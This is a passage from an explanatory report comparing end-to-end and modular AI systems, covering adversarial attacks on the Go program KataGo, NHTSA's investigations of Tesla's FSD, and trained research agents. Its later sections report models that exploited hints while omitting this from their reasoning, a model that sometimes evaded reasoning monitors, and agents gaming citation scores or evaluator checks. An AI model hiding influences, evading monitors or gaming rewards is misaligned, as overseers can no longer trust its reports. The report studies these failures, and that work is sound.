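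For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to beat an attacker and training the attacker to win again. In its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest as ordinary self-play. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 search steps. Another attacker, which had not taken part in the rounds, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The training gave some protection, especially with more search.

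This repair also weakened the network's ordinary play. With 4,096 search steps each, the original KataGo beat the repaired network in 66% of games. The researchers had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for better defence, and they mixed in self-play to limit that loss.

The nine rounds also show why attackers have an advantage. A defender has to train against many different attacks, and discovering them took far more computation than learning to stop them. Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, while defence training took 282 in total. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against the circular attacks almost every time, whatever the variation, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. KataGo learned to answer particular shapes without learning this general defence.

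The third repair tested whether the network's architecture caused the fault. KataGo uses a convolutional network, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points, and Wu's explanation depends on this. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can combine information from distant patches directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play, and it needed 32,768 search steps to play at the level of top human players. An attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 steps. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% at 512 steps.

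The convolutional architecture is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to exploit the other's mistake, so it rarely loses them a game. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, but the researchers did not test this. Changing the reward, as OneRec's engineers did, seems less promising because KataGo's reward already counts these games as losses.

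Tseng and colleagues tested networks released up to May 2024, but not the larger, stronger ones that KataGo began releasing that month. The 56% win rate is therefore evidence that about 17 months of retraining had not removed the fault, but it does not measure how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026.

### Why finding a concept does not repair it

A Go network's games show some of what it has learned. Silver and colleagues recorded when AlphaGo Zero first played the standard corner sequences that human professionals use, and found that it later preferred previously unknown variations. But the games do not show how the network represents an idea such as a safe group.

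Concept probing looks for such ideas in the activations. Researchers label a set of positions by whether a concept is present, then train a simple formula to predict the label from the activations h at one layer:

score = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from the labelled examples. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept. Researchers have found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which plays both chess and Go, and have taught grandmasters new concepts drawn from its network.

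A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information to choose moves. To test whether it does, engineers would have to alter the activations, much as Soligo and colleagues altered weights in their grid-world policies. A probe also requires someone to name the concept first, and nobody had a reason to look for rings in KataGo until an attacker began winning with them.

Engineers who find channels that respond to rings still do not know what values would produce the correct judgement. The channels also responded, though more weakly, when the ring was safe, so their activity is not just a sign that KataGo is making a mistake. Altering them might save some rings but make KataGo misjudge other positions. Comparing activations helped locate the fault but did not explain it fully enough for a local repair.

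### Would a hand-written rule have worked?

A rule for counting liberties would probably not have fixed the fault, because KataGo already had one. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary code counts the liberties and passes the counts to the network. Wu added this because Go networks sometimes failed to detect immediate captures of large groups. When the researchers broke a ring by changing one stone, the liberty counts stayed the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. The network could receive correct counts and still combine them wrongly with its other information.

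Counting liberties also does not show whether a group is safe. In one of Pelrine's games, KataGo's ring still had several liberties when it could no longer be saved, and Pelrine captured it nearly 40 moves later. A useful rule would have to examine possible moves by both sides, which is much harder than counting liberties.

Hand-written code has worked better for ladders, one of the first tactics that beginners learn. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, and each side has only one sensible reply. The sequence can run across the whole board, but it hardly branches, so a program can follow it to the end. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later than other basic ideas, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them. KataGo solves the problem by calculating ladders separately and giving the result to its network as an input.

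Engineers could try a rule for rings that overrides the network's move, as the passing rule does. It might make KataGo capture any enemy group trapped inside a ring of its own stones, which is how an amateur would defend. This could waste moves when the ring was already safe, and it would not change how the network evaluates positions. Engineers would also have to test the rule by training new attackers against it, because the passing rule worked perfectly against the attack it was written for but did nothing about rings.

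A rule for rings would also miss other kinds of faults. One attacker trained by Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 search steps without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevented KataGo from recapturing. KataGo made this mistake even though it already had an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

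## Driving: one network instead of perception, prediction and planning

A self-driving car has to detect what is around it, predict how other road users will move and choose a path. Engineers traditionally give these jobs to separate parts of the software. In end-to-end driving, one neural network turns camera images into steering and speed. Developers have mostly trained these networks to copy human drivers, and have used reinforcement learning less. Tesla describes its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) as an end-to-end network. US regulators have been investigating since 2024 whether FSD fails to detect when its cameras have a poor view. By October 2026 they had obtained many internal records but had not publicly established whether Tesla's repair worked.

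### What passes between the modules

Engineers call a driving system built in stages a modular stack. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of detected objects, prediction adds a likely path for each one, planning chooses the car's own path, and control turns that path into steering and braking. Real stacks have many more parts. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stanley, the car that won a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, had about thirty modules.

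After a crash, an engineer can check these outputs in order. If the car hit a cyclist who was missing from the object list, perception failed. If the list included the cyclist but the cyclist's predicted path led away from the road, prediction failed. If the object list and the prediction were both right, the engineer checks the planned path.

However, each boundary between modules discards information. Perception usually reduces a moving object to a bounding box, a three-dimensional frame around it, and later modules cannot recover anything the box leaves out. Tampuu and colleagues point out that the box often omits how certain the detection was. Their other example is a car hidden in darkness, whose headlights reflect off other objects. A planner that receives only boxes has no access to these reflections, but a network that receives the whole image could learn to use them.

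Engineers also have to anticipate what the planner will need. If a ball rolls into a residential street, a child may follow it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, braking sharply could cause a collision worse than hitting the ball. The perception team has to make the system detect balls, and the planning team has to make the planner respond to them differently in each setting. Tampuu and colleagues say that covering all such rare situations takes immense effort.

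### Copying human drivers

In 2020, Tampuu and colleagues called imitation learning the dominant method in end-to-end driving. A well-known example is a 2016 experiment by the chip maker Nvidia, which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control*, describe. Nvidia's researchers recorded less than a hundred hours of human driving and trained a network to minimise

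loss = (1/N) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

where sᵢ is the human's steering command for image i, ŝᵢ is the network's, and N is the number of images. The network learned to follow lanes and roads without separate modules for finding lane markings or planning a path. It was end-to-end from camera images to steering only.

Recordings of a human who stays near the centre of the lane contain no examples of how to return from the edge, which is a usual weakness of imitation learning. Nvidia's researchers added cameras pointing to the left and right, and paired their images with commands to steer back to the centre. Other teams disturbed the steering while a person was driving, so that the recordings included the driver's corrections. Tampuu and colleagues warn that this method may be too dangerous on real roads.

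Ordinary driving also dominates the recordings. A network can lower its average error by copying straight, steady driving very precisely, even if it handles rare situations badly. In one study that Tampuu and colleagues cite, adding more data made a network generalise worse. Hawke and colleagues at Wayve, a British self-driving company, dealt with part of this problem by dividing the steering angles into ranges and giving each example the weight

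weight = width of its range / number of examples in the range

Suppose near-straight driving covers 2 degrees and has 10,000 examples, while sharp turns cover 20 degrees and have 100. Each straight example gets a weight of 0.0002 and each sharp turn gets 0.2, a thousand times as much. The researchers weighted examples by speed in a similar way. The weighting helps with rare steering angles, but an emergency that calls for an ordinary steering angle and speed gets no extra weight.

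### What reinforcement learning can add

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can practise recovering from its own mistakes, and its reward can penalise a collision directly. Wayve trained such a policy on a real road in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018). It learned to follow a lane from a single camera's images in a handful of training runs. Ye and colleagues describe the reward in this kind of experiment as the distance the car travelled before a safety driver intervened. Drifting out of the lane made the driver take over, so the policy earned more reward by staying in it. The reward did not otherwise distinguish good driving from bad, so a jerky ride would earn as much as a smooth one unless it made the driver intervene.

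Lane following is a small part of driving, and researchers can't let a policy learn about collisions by causing them in traffic. They therefore do most reinforcement learning in simulators, where they face the same gap between simulation and reality that affected the racing drones. Some also limit exploration. One method that Ye and colleagues describe first learns from human demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to explore only a reasonable range of actions around them. In a driving simulator, it completed more trips than earlier methods and performed well in unfamiliar surroundings.

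Many of the policies in their survey receive a ready-made description of the scene, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, instead of camera images, and use it to choose a manoeuvre or a steering command. One learned to change lanes using a reward based on the car's position and the time the manoeuvre took, and succeeded in 100% of simulated tests. That result assumes accurate perception. In other designs, ordinary code checks each lane change against safety rules before the car carries it out.

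These policies replace planning and sometimes control, so engineers can still compare the scene description with the camera images when the car makes a mistake. If the description was right, the fault lies in the policy or in something after it. Engineers can't make this comparison if the policy works directly from images. Ye and colleagues say that nobody can cleanly separate the parts of such a network that recognise features from those that control the car.

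A scene description also makes it easier to add mistakes to the training data. ChauffeurNet, an imitation-learning system from the self-driving company Waymo, works from a top-down drawing of the road and the vehicles on it. The researchers altered recorded paths to include collisions and departures from the road, so the network trained on mistakes that the human drivers had not made. Tampuu and colleagues note that such changes are much harder to make to camera images.

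Researchers can also train one network on an easier version of the problem and have it teach another. In another study in the same survey, a first network learned to drive using an exact map of its surroundings. A second network then drove using only camera images, while the first supplied the correct command for every situation the second reached. This worked much better than training the second network on the original recordings. The finished policy doesn't need a map, but it also doesn't produce one that engineers could check.

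### Tesla's single network and Waymo's modules

In early 2022, Interconnects' *Clarifying RL*, a blog post by a researcher outside both companies, described Waymo as optimising each module and Tesla as training one model for everything. The post gives diagnostics as the main benefit of separate learned models, because engineers can test them without putting the whole system on the road. It also predicts that most companies will consider interpretability only when choosing between designs that perform equally well. The description is old and may not fit Waymo's current cars.

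In November 2026, Tesla announced version 15 of FSD as an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network", according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla says it trained an image-processing component on millions of internet videos and trained navigation on the routes its customers prefer. The release notes do not mention reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much FSD depends on it. In the notes, Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions but does not describe the test.

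Tesla's argument for learning from data rests partly on the size of its fleet. In a post quoted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla says its cars cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. It concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". A larger fleet encounters more rare events, but the network learns from them only if engineers find them in the recordings and give them enough weight. The study in which extra data made a network worse also shows that volume alone may not help. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator asks Tesla whether the claim matches what FSD has demonstrated in testing or use.

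### Readable side outputs

Engineers can make a single network produce readable information alongside its driving commands. They usually do this by adding a branch to the network. The early layers process the camera images, then one branch chooses the steering and speed while another draws a map of nearby objects. Training minimises a combined loss such as

loss = L_drive + βL_map

where L_drive measures errors in the driving commands, L_map measures the difference between the drawn map and a correct one, and β sets how much the map counts. The correct maps may come from people who label the images or from more accurate sensors. If the driving branch learns by reinforcement learning, its objective replaces L_drive.

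Both branches use the same early layers, so learning to draw the map may also help the network drive. But the map does not have to influence the driving. Suppose the early layers produce two numbers: p, the evidence for a pedestrian ahead, and b, the evidence for brake lights ahead. The branches compute

map score = p

braking = 0.1p + 0.9b

In the recordings, other cars had usually braked for the pedestrian too, so the network could copy the human driver well by relying on their brake lights. When a pedestrian steps into a road with no other cars, p is 1 and b is 0. The map shows the pedestrian with full confidence, but the car brakes at only a tenth of full force. Tampuu and colleagues say that imitation learning for driving is particularly prone to learning such misleading correlations.

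In a modular stack, the planner receives the object list, so adding a missing pedestrian to the list can change the planned path. In this example, editing the map would change nothing, just like editing the decoded speed in the SkyDreamer drone. Engineers can instead remove the pedestrian from the recorded image and rerun the network, as with the promotion in the stock-ordering example.

Engineers can similarly train a network to write reasons for its actions, using driving clips paired with written explanations. A sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian" may describe the scene correctly even if the car slowed because of the brake lights ahead. As with the recommenders' written explanations, only a sentence written before the action can have influenced it, and engineers can test whether it did by changing the sentence and checking whether the action changes.

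According to its release notes, version 15 of Tesla's FSD replaces "all of the explicit model signals" on the car's display with a single visualisation. The car generates a realistic moving picture from a virtual camera above it, which Tesla says lets drivers see what FSD is planning. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) reports that the model that steers the car also produces this picture. The picture and the driving are therefore more likely to use the same information, but they may still disagree. An investigator can automatically check an explicit signal, such as "traffic light: red", against a video, but a person or another program has to interpret a generated picture before it can be checked.

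### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car therefore needs to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for its cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system to recognise these conditions.

In November 2023, a car using FSD was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, prompted by four crashes. By 18 March 2026, it had identified nine, including the fatal one, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The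 analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This evidence locates the problem in detection and warning fairly well, but it doesn't show why detection failed. NHTSA does not blame the use of a single network. A modular system with the same cameras could also miss a car in bright glare. The investigation covers every version of FSD, so the cars that crashed may not all have had the same design.

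### The evidence NHTSA asked for

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. The table shows some of the evidence they covered and how it could help.

| Evidence requested | What it could help establish |
|---|---|
| Vehicle logs and video of each crash | What the cameras recorded and what the car did |
| A recreation of the driver's display | What the driver could have known |
| Drawings of the planned path and nearby road users | Whether the car planned to drive into something it had not detected |
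| Numbers of fog, glare and dust examples in the training data | Whether the detection system had enough relevant examples |
| Correct detections, false alarms and misses | How reliable the detection system is |
| Expected and actual crash reduction from each update | Whether the repair worked |

Most of these requests would suit a modular stack equally well. They are possible because Tesla's detection system has its own training data, error counts and confidence threshold for raising an alert, so engineers can test it without first explaining how the rest of FSD drives.

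Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms but increase misses. In a hypothetical test, the cameras are impaired in 100 of 1,000 clips. With a low threshold, the system detects 90 of the 100 and raises 60 false alarms. With a higher threshold, it raises only 10 false alarms but detects 70, so misses rise from 10 to 30. Drivers would get fewer needless warnings, and some might think the system had improved. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any such trade-off in its updates since April 2023.

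NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Investigators can examine this design choice without looking inside a network. Another request concerned an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

### Red lights and the order of the questions

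A second investigation shows why readable outputs may not be enough to locate a fault. It began in October 2025 with 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, mostly by running red lights or driving into opposing lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

Two months later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It also asked how the system classified the traffic light, whether the classification was accurate, what the car planned to do, what it showed the driver, and whether the display and the plan conflicted.

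These questions follow the order of a modular stack. If a modular car's log shows that it classified a light as red and then planned to cross the junction, the fault is probably in planning. The same entries are harder to interpret when they come from a single network, because the classification may come from a side branch that the driving branch does not use. The driving branch may have responded to something else, such as a green light for another lane. The log would still show that the car had enough information to recognise the red light.

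Answering such questions also takes a lot of human work. In January 2026, Tesla had 8,313 records left to review by hand and could process about 300 a day (Electrek, 2026). Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions about individual incidents at a rate of ten incidents a week, or eight weeks for 80 incidents, according to an NHTSA extension notice (2026).

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that investigators could reproduce the fault. NHTSA says that Tesla has "taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but does not say what Tesla changed. If Tesla corrected its map of the intersection, the repair would be local and might not help elsewhere. Retraining the network might help at similar intersections but could also change how the car drives at others. Testing only at Joppa would not show which of these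 changes Tesla had made.

### Did the visibility update work?

According to Tesla's own analysis, the updated detection system, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine visibility crashes. It would not necessarily have prevented them, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver has time to react. The update might not have affected the other six.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new method of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the effect of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Without those dates, investigators cannot compare crashes before and after the update. When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) said it would gather this information and examine six more incidents that might be related.

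Even with the dates, crash counts would be weak evidence. Suppose that an average of nine such crashes would normally happen in a given period, and that an update reduces the average to six. An update that did nothing would still be followed by six or fewer crashes about 21% of the time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so some may be missing from the count.

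Engineers could test the detection systems more directly by running recorded video from the crashes and from many ordinary drives in poor visibility through the old and new versions, then comparing how early each raised an alert and how often it raised a false one. This would not test whether drivers respond to the alerts. The counts NHTSA requested from Tesla could provide part of this evidence.

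Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about reducing false alarms to 23 September. Tesla said it needed more time to compile one part of that answer, the studies supporting the effectiveness of those changes. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to October 2026 and lists neither a recall over the visibility problem nor an end to the investigation.

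A recall would not settle the question either. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update to strengthen the safeguards against misuse of Autopilot, its older and separate driver-assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing its own tests and crashes in updated cars. Digital Trends points out that a high completion rate shows only that cars received an update, not that it worked.

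### What the public can check

NHTSA can examine far more than an independent engineer can. In August 2025, Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response in the visibility case, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's page, nearly all of which were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

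This secrecy has little to do with how Tesla built the network, since a company could just as easily withhold the object lists and planned paths of a modular stack. Readable intermediate outputs help the company's engineers and any regulator who obtains them, but they help outsiders only if someone publishes them. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) raised the same concern about redacted federal records of three more deaths. The filings list Autopilot or FSD as engaged, which does not establish that either system caused the crashes.

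## Research agents: one trained language model instead of a scripted workflow

A research agent uses a large language model to answer a question by searching for sources, reading them and writing a report with citations. Engineers can script this work, with a separate instruction for each step, or train one model by reinforcement learning to do the whole task. OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI both released trained agents in 2025. In the closest comparisons, trained agents scored higher than scripted ones, though part of the gain came from imitation learning. A language model writes out its reasoning and searches, so engineers can read them when an answer is wrong, but experiments show that the written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced the answer.

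### A script with an output at every step

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, gives a simple script for deciding whether to take iron supplements:

1. Clarify the question, such as which supplements and what benefits.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. For each paper, ask whether it addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
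4. Discard any paper that fails one of these tests.
5. Summarise the rest. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Ought, a machine learning lab, built a research assistant called Elicit on this principle. In an automated script, each step has its own prompt, a written instruction to the model, and ordinary code passes the result to the next step. The prompt for reading a paper might be "State who took part in this trial and what it found." The output is a short note that an engineer can compare with the paper. A final step can check each sentence of the summary against the notes.

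The shortest script of this kind is basic retrieval-augmented generation. The program searches once, adds the results to the prompt and asks the model for an answer.

### An agent that chooses its next step

A trained agent has no fixed order of steps. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with four actions: write reasoning, call a tool such as a search engine, cite a source, or give the final answer. After each action, the program adds the result to the text so far, and the model uses all of it to choose the next action. The agent is end-to-end from the question to the finished report, but the search engine is outside the network, and ordinary code limits each run to ten tool calls.

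OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that works for 5 to 30 minutes on each question. OpenAI trained a version of its o3 model by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. Some tasks had a known answer, and others had a rubric listing criteria for a good report. According to OpenAI's *Deep research* system card, another language model graded the responses against these answers and rubrics during training.

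Deep research answered 26.6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model. This comparison is weak evidence about the training method, because only deep research is listed as having a browser and a programming tool. On GAIA, a test that requires browsing and other tools, its lead over the previous best system was much smaller, 67.4% to 63.6%.

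Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports a rise from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, "almost entirely" through reinforcement learning. If the starting model had no search tools, part of that rise would come from the tools. The agent takes an average of 23 steps per task, and its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. In a correct run of T steps, step i receives

reward = r × γ^(T − i)

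where r is the reward for the answer and γ is a discount factor. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first step of a five-step run earns 0.66, while the first step of a twenty-step run earns 0.14. The agent therefore learns to avoid unnecessary searches. But the formula doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones, so a step that misreads a source still earns a reward if the final answer turns out to be right.

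Moonshot argues that scripts work but depend on a particular version of a language model, so engineers have to revise them by hand whenever the model or its tools change. It did not test this argument by comparing its model with a script, and says it left out workflows that combine several models because it wanted to measure the model itself.

### Comparisons with the same model

In a closer comparison, Shao and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four sets of long-answer questions, mostly about science and health. The table gives the average score (higher is better).

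| How the model worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 36.5 |
| Free choice of steps, no extra training | 31.9 |
| Free choice, after imitation learning | 53.9 |
| Free choice, after imitation and reinforcement learning | 65.6 |

The untrained model did worse when it chose its own steps. Imitation learning on about 16,000 example runs from GPT-5, a much stronger model, then added 22.0 points, and reinforcement learning added 11.7 more. The script in the first row is also a weak baseline, since it searches only once and has no separate steps for reading or checking.

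More elaborate scripts did better, although they used different models. Ai2 ScholarQA, a script for reviewing scientific papers that runs on Claude Sonnet, averaged 57.7. It almost matched the trained agent on the scientific questions it was designed for, scoring 87.7 to the agent's 88.3, but scored 32.0 on health questions, where the agent scored 52.8. It also cost $1.30 per question, while the agent cost about a fifth of a cent after an expensive final training run of 27,000 GPU-hours.

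A script greatly improved one trained agent. WebThinker, a larger model, averaged 28.9 when it worked freely and 50.2 when it followed a fixed procedure for writing reports. Agents of this type had mostly trained on questions with short answers, so the procedure probably made up for a skill they hadn't learned in training.

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on short questions, all using the same 7-billion-parameter model. A script that searched once gave exactly the right answer 24.3% of the time, and a version that first summarised the search results did so 26.9% of the time. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on 90,000 questions, reached 32.8%.

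A stronger model may benefit from choosing its own steps even without special training. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) used one model, Qwen3-Coder, to repair broken analysis code. On the hardest errors, two agent programs that let the model choose its steps had success rates 15.0 and 27.9 percentage points higher than a fixed prompt. This suggests that some of the advantage of trained agents comes from being free to react to what they find, although repairing code is different from web research.

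By 2026, developers were also combining trained agents with scripted workflows. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* describes an agent that scored 58.1 on GAIA after training. Adding a separate summarising tool and combining the answers from 16 runs raised its score to 71.8 without retraining. Moonshot's later Kimi K2.5 has a coordinating model that assigns work to helper models. According to *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Moonshot kept the helper models fixed during training, partly because the final result does not show which model was responsible for it.

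### How often written reasoning mentions what mattered

A racing drone's policy outputs only thrust and rotation rates, whereas a research agent's log contains its searches, the pages it received and the reasoning it wrote in between. The program logs the searches and pages, so an engineer can trust that the agent received a particular page. The reasoning is less reliable because the model writes it, and it may be incomplete or wrong about why the agent gave its answer.

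*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Some hints presented the answer as a person's suggestion, and others placed it in accompanying data. For example, a model might answer B without a hint but C when the prompt says a professor favours C. The hint probably changed the answer, so Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

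In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. They acknowledged a person's suggestion in 53.9% of cases, and the least acknowledged kind of hint in 35.5%. Training method and model family predicted how often a model acknowledged hints better than its size did.

The exact percentages depend on who or what classifies the cases. Three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who reads only the final answers may therefore miss an influence shown in the full log.

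Young also describes an earlier experiment by Chen and others with the same kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This last result is more worrying for trained agents, because the reward encouraged the behaviour that the models left out of their reasoning.

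*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation of such tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to option C, and the model might then choose C because of the argument it writes out. That argument would be a real cause of the answer but an incomplete explanation of it. Mentioning the hint can also be misleading, since a model may compare its answer with the hint only at the end, when the hint no longer affects the answer.

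A more direct test is to change the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes, as with a self-driving car's written reasons. Young describes work by Lanham and others, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Engineers therefore can't measure this dependence once and assume that the result holds for every question an agent receives.

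Developers also doubt that this record will stay as useful as it is now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released in September, says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of a "substantial decrease". In adversarial tests, the model could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says that preserving readable reasoning remains a core research goal, but that it also needs ways to check models without relying on what they write.

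A model's architecture may also affect how much of its reasoning people can read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation before writing the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune they mainly fear that other companies will follow OpenAI and extend the technique until people cannot read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable.

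### Supervising the steps or the result

Stuhlmüller and Byun distinguish process-based systems, which divide a task into steps that people understand and supervise directly, from outcome-based systems, which are trained on the final result. They compare process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had never launched one before, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

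They give two reasons for supervising the process. First, some questions, such as the effects of a policy over several decades, have no result to train on for a long time. Second, training on results rewards whatever raises the score, including ways of fooling the measure. If people instead understand each part and why it should work, they can check the work without waiting for the result.

The research agents provide small examples of the second problem. Shao and colleagues report that an agent can raise its citation score by copying text word for word from its sources. The citations in such a report would be accurate, but the agent would not have combined the sources.

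Training on results can also change what a readable step means. Zeng and colleagues trained workflows on mathematics and programming problems. In one workflow, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator either accepts it or returns it with criticism. Both roles received the same reward, based only on the final answer. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy in mathematics rose from 28.7% to 57.6%. A single model trained alone reached 49.9%.

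However, the evaluator had mainly learned to detect answers that had hit the length limit. In one trained system, it sent back only 2 of the 99 answers that were finished but wrong. An engineer who trusted a "correct" verdict would often be mistaken, because the verdict meant something closer to "finished". A simple rule that sent back every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained evaluator in the two larger models. Engineers could use that rule instead and know exactly what it checks.

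Stuhlmüller and Byun accept that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure, and that trained image and language systems have outperformed those built from separate parts. Members of OpenAI's team also argue for end-to-end training in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, where they recommend optimising an agent for the task it will do. A script can only take the steps its designers anticipated. If a paper mentions an unpublished follow-up trial, an agent can search for it immediately, but the iron-supplement script has no step for this.

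People also misjudge steps, and the workers in the block-world study probably missed more than half of the language module's errors. If a supervisor approves a convincing but wrong summary, training on that approval teaches the model to write more summaries like it. Expert supervision is also expensive, which is why Zhang and colleagues rejected human labelling of search steps.

They estimated the value of each step automatically instead. From a given step, the program completes the task k times and calculates

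value = (1/k) Σ vⱼ × α^nⱼ

where vⱼ measures how close the answer from completion j is to the correct one, nⱼ is the number of steps in that run, and α is at most 1. Suppose α is 0.9 and four completions include two correct answers after three steps, one after four steps and one wrong answer. The value is (0.729 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0) / 4 = 0.53.

With about 5,000 training questions, an agent trained on these step values answered 34.5% of test questions exactly, compared with 21.3% for one trained only on final answers. One reason is that training only on final answers penalises the correct steps that came before a mistake. With 10,000 questions, the agent trained only on final answers reached 32.0%, so more data closed most of the gap. The first agent also had an advantage because it learned from steps generated by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

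This result supports more detailed feedback, but it is weak evidence for Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument. The step values still come from final answers, so a misreading that leads to the right answer scores well. The evidence for supervision by people is stronger in mathematics, where OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on judgements of individual steps was more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI said it did not know whether this would hold in other fields, and a step in a proof is usually easier to judge than the choice of what to search for next.

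### One misread source in both designs

Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements reduce tiredness in adults who are not anaemic. In this invented example, a trial found a benefit only for those with low iron stores, but the report says that everyone benefited.

With a script, an engineer can read each step's output in order. The search step found the trial, and the reading step produced the note "Iron reduced tiredness in non-anaemic adults." The paper limits this finding to people with low iron stores, so the mistake occurred in the reading step. The engineer can correct the note and rerun only the summary to check that no later step introduced another mistake.

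The easiest repair is to edit the reading prompt to make the model state which participants the result applies to. The search step's prompt stays the same, but the edit changes how the model reads every paper, so the engineer should run the old and new prompts on a saved set of papers and compare the notes. The engineer could also add a step that compares each note with the passage it came from. That step may miss mistakes too, especially if the same model does both the reading and the checking.

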